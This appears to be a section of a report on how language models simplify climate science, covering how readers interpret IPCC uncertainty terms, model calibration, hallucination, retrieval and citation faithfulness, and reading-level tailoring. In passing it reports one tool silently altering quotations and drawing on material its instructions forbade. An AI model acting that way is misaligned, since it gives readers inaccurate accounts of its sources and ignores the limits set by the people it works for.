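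Shortening explains only part of this. A model's own belief in a claim doesn't seem to explain the rest, since belief had almost no correlation with the direction of the change. Setting the temperature to 0 increased the changes in certainty by 9 to 20%, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found that it reduced overgeneralisation. A service that lowers the temperature to reduce overgeneralisation might therefore make findings sound more certain.

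Belem and colleagues reduced these errors somewhat by telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original. The share of altered paraphrases fell from 51% to 40%, and the share of altered news versions fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors overstated certainty about as often as they understated it, so a service using these instructions could look unbiased on average while getting about four sentences in ten wrong.

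None of the findings came from IPCC reports. A model may be more likely to keep an explicit label such as "(medium confidence)" than a "may" in the middle of a sentence, or it may delete the label as jargon.

### What readers make of the official words

When a model keeps the IPCC's term for a probability, lay readers still have to interpret it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how they do so in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also consult the IPCC's table of terms. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, with one group given the IPCC's own range and the other a narrower one.

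| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, words only | Median reading, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The "words only" column includes people who could consult the table, and having it helped them a little. When the text had no numbers, readers interpreted the terms as probabilities too close to 50%, and a quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the numbers in the text cut the share of interpretations outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. The results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers reworded some of those sentences as double negatives, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue".

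A much larger study in 2014 found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's probability terms as too close to 50%. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that 27% of people correctly understood the IPCC's meaning from words alone, and 40% did when numbers were added. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people read "very likely" as around 70%, and adding numbers doubled how often people correctly read the most extreme terms.

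Keeping the official term is not enough for a lay reader. An answer that copies "very likely" from the IPCC is faithful, but many readers will come away less sure than the scientists are. Models tend to make the opposite error when rewriting, by overstating certainty. Showing numbers with the terms reduces the problem, but 60% of people in the larger study still misread the terms when they saw both. Budescu has also proposed changing the definitions to match ordinary usage, so that "likely" might mean 60–85%.

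Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, found that "unlikely" also makes scientists seem to disagree. In one of eight experiments, 48% of readers thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues. Only 22% thought so when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it, although readers gave the two phrases similar probabilities, 24% and 19%. In another experiment, stating a 10–33% probability also suggested more agreement than "unlikely" did. A model could therefore improve on the IPCC's own wording for low-probability outcomes by replacing "unlikely".

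A model that simplifies a statement of uncertainty needs to choose the replacement wording carefully. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven words and phrases. The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher values. "Possible" had the largest gap, averaging about 51% for models and 37% for people, and people were split between values near zero and near 50%. "A rise of 2 m is possible" would therefore be a poor summary of the IPCC's low-confidence warning about sea-level rise.

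A "probably" in a chat answer can also reflect the model's uncertainty about its own answer rather than scientists' uncertainty about the climate. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether such words, converted to the probabilities people assign them, predict when a model's answer is right. The words predicted this better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Wording such as "the IPCC considers this likely" at least makes clear whose judgement it is.

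### Can a model tell how confident the experts are?

A model answering from training alone has no source text to copy a confidence level from, so it has to remember or estimate the level. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, tested this by collecting 8,094 sentences from the Sixth Assessment that end with a confidence label. They removed the labels from 300 and asked models to choose among low, medium, high and very high. Random guessing would get 25% right. GPT-4 got 44%, or 47% after seeing four worked examples, and three non-experts averaged 36%.

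All three models in that first test rated low- and medium-confidence statements too high. This is partly an effect of guessing, since anyone who is unsure and mostly answers "medium" or "high" will overrate the weakest findings and underrate the strongest. But guessing this way would not produce a large upward error on average, so it doesn't explain why Cohere's Command-XL's ratings were about 0.7 of a level too high overall. GPT-4's overall error was under 0.1 of a level.

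The same researchers repeated the test on newer models, including some that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), the best model without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 48.7%. A far smaller model they had trained on the other ClimateX sentences scored 53.7%. Most of the models still tended to be overconfident.

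To measure the effect of longer reasoning, they varied how many word-pieces Gemini 2.5 Flash could use before answering.

| Reasoning allowance (word-pieces) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 (worst result) | 35.7% |
| 24,576 (maximum) | 41.7% |

Overconfidence grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21% with a reasoning budget of 384. The paper's abstract concludes that larger reasoning budgets consistently impair calibration, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. A little reasoning seemed to help, and the model was as accurate with the largest budget as with none. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so some of the variation may be chance. It is safer to conclude that more reasoning did not reliably help this one model.

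Search had a much larger effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence, rather than reasoning, limits performance. But the IPCC's reports are online, labels included, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the model found the original sentence. Finding it would be a good result for a climate service, but wouldn't help with a new study that no panel has yet given a confidence level.

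Both Gemini models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models. The task also requires only a label, not an explanation, so even a perfect score would not show that a model's prose conveys the right degree of certainty. Judging that requires rating the whole answer, for example with the framework by Bulian and colleagues discussed later.

### Must a simple message leave uncertainty out?

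The case for leaving it out goes roughly like this:

1. A reader with little background can take in only a few points, so a simple message has to be short.
2. Every range, probability or condition makes the message longer and adds a point.
3. Lay readers misread statements of uncertainty or have no use for them, so the space is better spent on something else.
4. A simple message should therefore leave uncertainty out.

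It is reasonable to keep a beginner's message short, but stating the uncertainty adds only a few words. "The sea will rise by a metre by 2100" has nine words. "If emissions are very high, the sea will probably rise by 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100" has 17. Of the eight extra words, five state the emissions condition, two give the range and one is "probably".

The argument fails because readers can use this information. Without the emissions condition, the message implies that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Readers often misread the IPCC's likelihood terms, but Budescu's experiments support adding numbers to the words, and deleting the words would leave readers with no indication of uncertainty. Some uncertainty can be left out, as when "virtually certain" is replaced with "will", because a lay reader would draw the same conclusion from either.

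Ranges have a drawback besides their length. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues ran five experiments in which 923 people saw a wide and a narrower forecast of the same quantity, for example warming of 1.1–6.4°C and of 2.2–5.4°C. Most said that the wide range conveyed more uncertainty. When asked which was more likely to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one, though it contains every value in the narrower one. A reader who sees "0.6 to 1 metre" may therefore conclude that the scientists don't know much. Saying separately that the sea will certainly rise might prevent this, but the experiments didn't test it.

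Here is a version of the sea-level paragraph for a reader with little science background:

> *Made-up example:* The world's seas will keep rising this century. If greenhouse gas emissions are very high, the average rise between about 2000 and 2100 will probably be 0.6 to 1 metre. With deep cuts, it will probably be 0.3 to 0.6 metres. "Probably" means at least a two-in-three chance. Scientists have only medium confidence in these ranges, and with very high emissions they can't rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres, because they don't know enough about how the ice sheets will behave.

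This is about 25 words longer than the faulty answer for the London reader. It leaves out the intermediate scenario and combines the two lowest, whose ranges are the same after rounding. "Medium confidence" is the hardest part to simplify, because a reader may well take it to mean a 50% chance. "The evidence for these ranges is incomplete" would avoid that misreading, but could equally describe low confidence. Budescu's experiments covered only the likelihood terms, so they don't show which wording works better.

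## Invented details, and what retrieved sources do about them

An answer can get a finding's scope and certainty right and still contain an invented detail, meaning a specific claim, number, quotation or reference that the model produced without support. Most people call this a hallucination. The flood at Greenwich in the made-up London answer is an example.

An invented detail is harder to check than an omitted one. If an answer drops the emissions scenario, anyone who opens the source can restore it. The Greenwich flood is not in the source, but it could still have happened, so someone has to look for evidence elsewhere, and for a small local flood there may be little to find. The two faults also affect different measures, since omissions lower coverage and inventions lower faithfulness.

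Invented references are the easiest invented details to catch, since a paper either exists or doesn't. They used to be very common. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, researchers could verify only 60 (37%) of the 162 references that a chat tool running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, had added to its answers unprompted. An invented number is harder to notice because it may fall within a reasonable range, as one metre does for London. An invented anecdote may be the hardest to rule out, and may also be the part of the answer a reader remembers.

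### Why models invent

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek and Llama 4 gave three different titles, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), traces such errors to both stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training documents. Kalai and colleagues relate this to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid, with true statements and random plausible errors in equal numbers. Writing a valid statement is harder than judging one, because the writer has to avoid every invalid alternative. They prove that

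error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses to a question, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has one valid answer and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and is usually small after this stage. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones.

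Models can learn to judge statements that follow a pattern, such as "ice melts when the air warms", but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. A model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

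The same reasoning suggests that tailoring an answer to the reader's town is risky, because the answer is more likely to depend on facts that appeared once or never in the model's training data. Thousands of documents give the IPCC's global sea-level ranges, but perhaps only one council report records how high the water rose in a particular street.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the second stage of training often teaches a model to guess when it should teach it to admit ignorance, because developers want high scores on standard tests and most of these reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 30% sure of a year scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know.

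They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, an error costs nine points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − 9 × (1 − p)

points, which is above zero only when p is more than 0.9. The 30% guess would lose six points on average.

The proof covers idealised facts and models that have completed only the first stage of training. A model can always decline to answer, so the proof does not make invention inevitable. The account of the second stage is an argument about incentives rather than an experimental result. It fits exam questions better than it fits the Greenwich flood, an example that nobody asked for and the answer did not need.

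### Why a simpler explanation needs additions

The request for a simple explanation may account for details like the flood. A beginner usually needs a cause, an example or a comparison, and a scientific summary often supplies none of them. The IPCC's sea-level paragraph gives ranges, scenarios and confidence levels, but it doesn't explain why water expands or what a metre of sea-level rise would mean on a familiar street. A model asked to explain the paragraph to a beginner has to take such explanations and examples from its training.

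Popular explanations in the training text are full of places, dates and people. After a sentence such as "Londoners have already felt the effects", a model is therefore likely to name a specific event, even if it has no reliable record of one. Models can also invent claims to suit the beliefs in a user profile, as the later discussion of a sceptical persona shows.

This mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. No one seems to have measured whether the same model invents more details when it explains a climate source to a beginner than when it summarises the source for an expert.

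A ban on all additions would also remove useful ones. "A metre is about the height of a kitchen worktop" is not in the IPCC report, but it is harmless. If Kalai and colleagues are right about rare facts, a service could reasonably let the model use widely documented general knowledge, such as the fact that water expands as it warms, and require a source for every name, date, place and figure.

### How retrieval works

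Retrieval, which puts passages from a document collection into the prompt, can supply such sources. ChatClimate, an early climate chatbot, shows the usual procedure. Vaghefi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *chatClimate*, built it from GPT-4 and the IPCC's Sixth Assessment in these steps:

1. Software converts the reports from PDF files to text and cuts the text into short passages.
2. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
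3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software compares this with the stored vectors and picks the five closest passages.
4. The software puts those passages into the prompt above the question, each with its report and page number.
5. GPT-4 writes an answer and includes the reports and pages as references.

The comparison in step 3 is a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Real vectors are very long, but two numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose a question about sea level has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a passage about melting ice has (0.9, 0.4), and one about climate finance has (0.1, 0.9). The ice passage scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96 and the finance passage scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62, so the ice passage ranks higher.

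A passage that resembles the question gets a high score even if it doesn't answer it. A passage about global sea level may closely resemble a question about sea level in Edinburgh but give the wrong figure for the city. In step 5, the model generates its references one word-piece at a time, like the rest of the answer, and no step compares the finished sentence with the passage. The entailment checks described later are one way to add that comparison.

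### GPT-4 with and without the IPCC reports

Vaghefi and colleagues put 13 questions to three versions of the chatbot in 2023: GPT-4 alone, a version that had to answer only from the retrieved passages, and a hybrid that could also use what GPT-4 had learned in training. The two versions with retrieval had instructions to reply "I don't know" if they lacked the information. IPCC authors on the research team rated each answer's accuracy from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table shows nine of the questions.

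| Question | Hybrid | Passages only | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it still possible to limit warming to 1.5°C? | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| When will we reach 1.5°C? | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| What does overshoot mean? | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Have emissions reductions fallen for some countries? | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Where is the majority of climate finance going? | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Which regions will be disproportionally affected? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
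| What is climate justice? | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| What is maladaptation? | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Will glaciers in Scotland melt? | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Vaghefi and colleagues conclude that the hybrid was the most accurate. On these nine questions it averaged 4.3, against 4.2 for the version limited to retrieved passages and 2.4 for GPT-4 alone. Both versions that use retrieval scored far higher than GPT-4 alone, but the difference between them is too small to mean much.

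Even the large difference is partly due to how the test was set up. GPT-4 without retrieval received no hint that the questions were about climate. Asked what "overshoot" means, it gave definitions from ecology, economics, engineering and physics. It defined "maladaptation" generally, as poor fit to an environment, but in climate policy the word means a measure that ends up increasing climate risks. One sentence of context might have prevented both errors. The raters could also tell the versions apart, because only those with retrieval gave page references.

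The question about Scotland shows how a model can add to what it retrieves. Scotland has had no glaciers for thousands of years. The version limited to retrieved passages answered that it did not have enough information. The hybrid found a passage about glaciers in general, applied it to Scotland, and called the melting of Scottish glaciers "very likely", a term from the IPCC's likelihood scale. As instructed, it labelled the last part of its reasoning as its own knowledge, but the false claim came first and had no label. GPT-4 alone also gave a false answer, that Scotland has a few small glaciers.

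The answers about when warming will reach 1.5°C contained a less obvious error. Both versions with retrieval gave 2030 to 2052, "if the current rate of warming continues" in the hybrid's wording, and cited the Sixth Assessment. The cited passage attributes that range to the IPCC's 2018 special report. The page reference is correct, but a reader would mistake the older report's conclusion for the new assessment's own estimate. The raters gave these answers a 5 and a 4.

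### The right evidence, misread

A retrieval system can fail because it finds the wrong sources or because the model misreports the right ones. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (July 2026) tested these failures separately, using a small model meant to run on a personal device. When the model was shown more of each source it had retrieved, the share of its cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. When it was given exactly the right sources, showing it more of each one raised the share from 37% to 58%. Seeing more of each source therefore made the model's citations more faithful, but having better sources did not.

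Coverage was a separate problem. The model cited only about 40% of the evidence it should have used, because the search had missed much of the rest. Reading more of each retrieved document could not fix that. Larger models may do better on both problems, but the two should still be distinct.

Retrieval can also supply numbers instead of passages. ClimSight, discussed later, uses climate data for a chosen place, while *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) runs a scientific simulator to answer each question. Its climate simulator is an emulator, a fast approximation of full climate models, that takes settings such as a place, a year, an emissions scenario and changes in carbon dioxide or methane, and returns a temperature.

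A language model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the climate tests) first writes five answers to the same question without the simulator, and the system splits them into atomic claims. It selects claims that have weak support among the five answers and that the simulator can test. A model then translates the question into simulator settings. The software runs the simulator and turns the result into a sentence, and a model corrects the selected claims to match that result.

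Across climate, epidemic and traffic questions, the share of true claims was on average 16.3% higher than with the best competing method, and the answers contained 30.4% more distinct true claims. But the reference answers came from the same simulators, so a claim that a simulator covers counts as "true" if it agrees with the simulator, which may be wrong about the world.

Xu and colleagues also found about 165 explicit errors (0.78%) among about 21,000 atomic claims. In about 70% of these errors, the system had retrieved the correct simulator output, but the model misinterpreted the number or its context when rewriting the claim. About 25% were wrong decisions about whether the simulator could test a claim, and about 5% came from failing to turn the question into the right simulator settings.

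The categories that make up the 0.78% all concern the system's retrieving and correcting steps, so the figure is not the share of false statements in the final answers. Claims that the system never selected for checking could still be false. The breakdown is more informative than the total. One of the climate questions asked whether the projected warming in the Russian city of Syktyvkar between 2006 and 2040 was negligible, modest or significant, with cut-offs at 0.2°C and 1°C. The correct answer was "modest", at 0.29°C. A model given the correct temperatures still has to subtract one from the other and choose the matching word. Turning numbers into words like "modest" is a large part of simplifying a projection, so a tailored answer offers many chances to make this mistake.

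### Real references that do not support the sentence

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes three conditions for a good citation: the source exists, it supports the specific claim, and it suits the reader's situation. A citation to the IPCC's global sea-level range, for example, can meet the first two conditions but not suit a reader in Edinburgh. Retrieval helps most with the first condition, because the system starts from real documents.

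In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup, a system that generates medical questions, collects models' answers, and checks whether the cited sources support the statements in them. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), used GPT-4 as the checker and found that it agreed with doctors 88% of the time.

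*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2025 results in which between 50 and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. About 30% of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. The percentages for whole responses are higher partly because one unsupported statement is enough to keep a response from being fully supported. If each statement had an independent 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of ten-statement answers would be fully supported (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

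In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models in May 2026 on general research questions. The models searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software then extracted each claim with its link and tried to open the page. Another model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim. The table shows seven of the models.

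| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually see that it covers the right topic, and may not check further. Newer versions were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than 5.2. All of these models have since been superseded.

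The figures in the last column may be somewhat too low. When several sentences came before a citation, the software assigned the citation to all of them, including any it was not meant to support. A claim also failed if the judging model's verdict was uncertain. These choices might account for some of the failures, but they applied to every model, so they don't obviously explain the range from 39 to 77%.

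Onweller and colleagues found that the share of supported claims fell when they let models make more tool calls, such as web searches. When they raised the limit from 2 calls to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which they report as 42%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, by contrast, reading more helped, but that experiment increased how much the model read of each source, while Onweller and colleagues let it collect more material overall. A model that gathers many pages may mix up their contents, which is the explanation Onweller and colleagues favour but did not test directly. It may also rely on search snippets, like the research systems Singha Roy and colleagues studied. For a climate service, having the model read a few relevant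 documents at length is probably a better starting point than a wide search.

More references can mislead readers in another way. According to research summarised in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), people find an answer more credible when it has more citations, whether or not the citations support it. Someone with little science background would also find the citations hard to check.

### A test against 102 known articles

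In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues ran a more complete test, on weather rather than medicine. Their topic was the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. A published review had already identified 102 articles that mention it, so the researchers could count how many the AI tools missed. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, were coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser.

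| Tool | Model | Articles found | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | – |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | – |

Without controlled library access, the five tools together found 57 of the articles. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so its true total may be higher. Logging in to a university library nearly doubled Codex's result and raised Claude Code's more than fivefold, so access clearly limited the searches. Subscriptions were not the only barrier, because some websites also blocked automated visitors from free articles. Together, the tools found 78% of the articles dated 2020 or later, but only 48% of those from the preceding 25 years. An answer to the public based on such a search could therefore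 miss much of the older evidence without any sign that it is missing.

The researchers then gave the PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from uploaded documents, which ran on Gemini 3.5. The tools therefore didn't have to search for the articles. All three recognised the 18 articles that discuss the plume at length. But of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing, Claude Code put 40% in the same group, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. A summary based on these classifications would make the plume look better studied than it is.

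The tools copied text more reliably than they interpreted it. All 100 quotations from Codex and all 101 from Claude Code appeared word for word in the articles they cited. NotebookLM altered seven of its 101 quotations without marking the changes, and many of its page numbers were wrong. Later, in a literature synthesis, NotebookLM attributed a sentence to a 2024 article that does not contain it. The sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript, although the instructions had forbidden outside material.

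In the five searches and three syntheses, the tools named only articles that exist. This is a great improvement on the early GPT-4 tool, though the tasks differed. A sixth search, by NotebookLM, named one article that doesn't exist, but the researchers had excluded that search because it used the published list of articles.

Two experts, who did not know which tool had written each synthesis, found the syntheses largely accurate, with some errors that checking the references would not reveal. The instructions allowed the word "consensus" only where the sources demonstrated one, yet NotebookLM's synthesis included the phrase "absolute consensus". One synthesis wrongly described the plume as a warm, moist layer, an error also found in several of the articles. The plume was originally defined as warm, dry air above a moist layer.

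Both experts rated the syntheses lower for insight than for accuracy. Al Kalbani and colleagues blame this partly on their own instructions, which penalised unsupported statements but did not encourage justified interpretation. They tested only one topic, with one run per tool, so they could not separate the effect of the instructions from the limits of the models. A climate service that restricts its model to the retrieved passages may have the same problem, because a beginner often needs an explanation that the passages don't contain.

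## Fitting the explanation to what the reader knows and can do

Rewriting a scientific text for a beginner usually means changing the wording, reordering the points, leaving some out and adding explanations. An engineer would need a different selection of points and fewer explanations. Each kind of change can be harmless or misleading, as these made-up rewrites of the IPCC's sea-level paragraph show.

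| Change | Harmless | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Global mean sea level" becomes "the average height of the world's seas" | "Global mean sea level" becomes "the sea near you" |
| Order | The near-certain rise comes first, then the ranges | The possible 2 m rise comes first, and the likely ranges come at the very end |
| Selection | The intermediate scenario goes | Every scenario except the highest goes |
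| Added explanation | "Water takes up more room as it warms" | "This will put most coastal towns under water" |

Reordering the statements doesn't change any of them, so checking each claim separately would reveal no errors, but a reader who stops early still gets the wrong impression. The other three changes can alter the content.

Advice on climate action also means selecting actions the reader can take. A renter who never hears about heat pumps usually loses little. The omission matters more if the renter is about to buy a house, or concludes that heating has nothing to do with emissions.

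Even changing only the vocabulary can remove information, because technical terms often carry meaning that everyday words lack. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, had GPT-4o-mini simplify summaries of computer science papers for scientists and engineers in other fields. In one summary, "arbitrary threshold" became "chosen limit", which omits the fact that the researchers had no particular reason for choosing it.

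Readers preferred the model's version for understanding in 73 of 92 comparisons. Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries, with instructions to keep technical terms where accuracy required them and to preserve the strength and scope of the claims. In one, they changed the model's "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". Im and Färber did not show the edited versions to readers like those in the comparisons, so nobody knows how much harder the corrections made the summaries to read.

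When a model selects what to tell a reader, it can keep a study's topic but leave out its point. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) trains a model to write science news that people learn from and compares its articles with those of an untrained baseline. The baseline articles were often on the right subject but left out a negative finding, a numerical comparison or the mechanism behind a result.

Models also sometimes simplify too little. *Sci2Pol* (2025) compares two briefs for policymakers on a paper about cutting emissions from buildings and transport. The expert's brief explained the study's three scenarios in plain words: people use less energy, adopt more efficient technology, or switch to electricity and other alternatives to fossil fuels. DeepSeek-V3's brief listed jargon and acronyms without explaining them, so a policymaker could have read an accurate account of the methods and understood very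 little of it.

### Aiming for a reading level

Developers often express the target as a school grade. The best-known measure, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, estimates the US grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The formula counts lengths and nothing else. Here is what it gives for three made-up versions of a sea-level statement.

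| Version | Grade |
|---|---|
| "The sea will rise by a metre." | 0.6 |
| "If emissions are very high, the sea will probably rise by up to a metre." | 6.8 |
| "Emissions may get very high. If so, the sea will probably rise by up to a metre." | 3.7 |

The first version has the best score and is the least accurate. Splitting the longer sentence in two lowers the reading grade by about three and keeps the condition and the "probably", but deleting them lowers it further. A system that optimises only the reading grade is therefore rewarded for deleting the words that limit a claim.

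*RephQA* (2025), a test of health answers, tries a training reward that increases as an answer gets closer to grade 6 and uses fewer professional terms. A reward like that needs a separate check on content, such as the "fidelity gate" in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which stops a system from improving its readability score by removing content. The same paper summarises earlier research in which models moved a text towards the requested level but often missed it and often changed the meaning.

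Explicit instructions to stay within the source can also make text harder to read. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) found this effect in all three models it tested, which wrote health summaries from patient records. With GPT-4o, the instructions raised the Flesch–Kincaid grade by 1.39 standard deviations, and adding retrieval raised it by only another 0.26. *FactPICO* (2024) found the same trade-off between accuracy and readability, as simpler summaries of medical trials contained more false additions.

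A service could also let readers set the level themselves. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, built a chat interface with a slider from 1 to 5 and tried it with 16 people, mostly academics, exploring unfamiliar technical topics. Thirteen liked the flexibility. All 16 wanted less jargon when they moved the slider down, and 13 also wanted less information.

The models were not very dependable at adjusting jargon to the reader's expertise. Panigrahi and August had models write five versions of expert-written answers to 98 scientific questions, for audiences from a college student to a senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar English words. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, increased jargon at every step up in expertise for 46% of the questions, and GPT-5.1 did so for 5%. This is a strict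 standard because it requires four correct steps in a row. The best result rose to 80% when the audiences ranged from a child to an expert.

No model increased the number of separate facts at every step for more than 43% of the original questions, so a reader who moved the slider up for more detail could get fewer facts. Length nearly always increased, but a longer text isn't always harder. One supposedly more advanced version was longer because it explained in plain words a term that the version below had left unexplained. The study did not check whether the facts stayed correct from one level to the next.

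### Do people understand the simpler version better?

Readability scores and readers' opinions are poor substitutes for a comprehension test. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 150 people without medical training read summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts. Each abstract had one summary written by people and six written by GPT-4 under instructions that emphasised different qualities, such as simplicity or faithfulness. Readers rated the summary and answered three multiple-choice questions on the study's motivation, methods and results.

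GPT-4's summaries scored significantly easier on readability formulas than the human-written ones, and readers rated them about as highly. But people who read the human-written summaries answered significantly more questions correctly. The summaries GPT-4 wrote when asked for simplicity got the lowest simplicity ratings of all.

Readers who said a summary gave them the background they needed also tended to answer more questions correctly. The added background seemed to help, but this is only a correlation, and people who understood a text for other reasons may also have judged its background more favorably. The finding fits the earlier point that beginners need explanations that a scientific abstract leaves out.

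The participants were paid online workers, and only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses passed the attention and timing checks. Guo and colleagues ran the main comparison on all 1,346 but report similar patterns in the smaller set. Neuroscience News reports the opposite result from a study by Markowitz in *PNAS Nexus*, in which GPT-4's summaries improved public understanding compared with human-written ones. So GPT-4 could evidently do better or worse than human writers depending on the texts, instructions and questions.

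A much larger experiment at Google found that simplified text improved comprehension without being tailored to individual readers. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original passages, versions simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. The simplified versions raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2% overall, and by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20%.

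Readers' confidence rose in more subjects than their accuracy did, and Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor guide to comprehension.

The researchers had worked hard to preserve the content. Over 824 rounds, software revised the model's instructions, scoring each attempt by its readability minus a penalty for errors. The penalty was four points for an added falsehood, two for a missing claim and one for a loss of specificity. Even so, there was an error in the passage with the biggest improvement, where correct answers to one question rose by 38 percentage points. The original described a lung disease as "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, but the simplified version called it "a lung condition that's becoming more common".

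The question covered only what the disease does to the lungs, so the mistake could not lower anyone's score. A climate text could make the same kind of mistake by presenting better detection of small floods as an increase in floods. A comprehension test measures only the points its questions cover, so tests of simplified science would need questions about scope and certainty to catch this kind of error.

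### Fifty readers and their own questions

The most detailed test of tailored summaries on real readers concerns health. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States with no medical background, 50 of whom completed the study. Each participant read summaries of six medical reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. For the first three, they read Cochrane's own plain-language summary, written by experts. For the other three, they saw the scientific abstract and asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions. The chatbot then wrote a new summary of the abstract based on the conversation.

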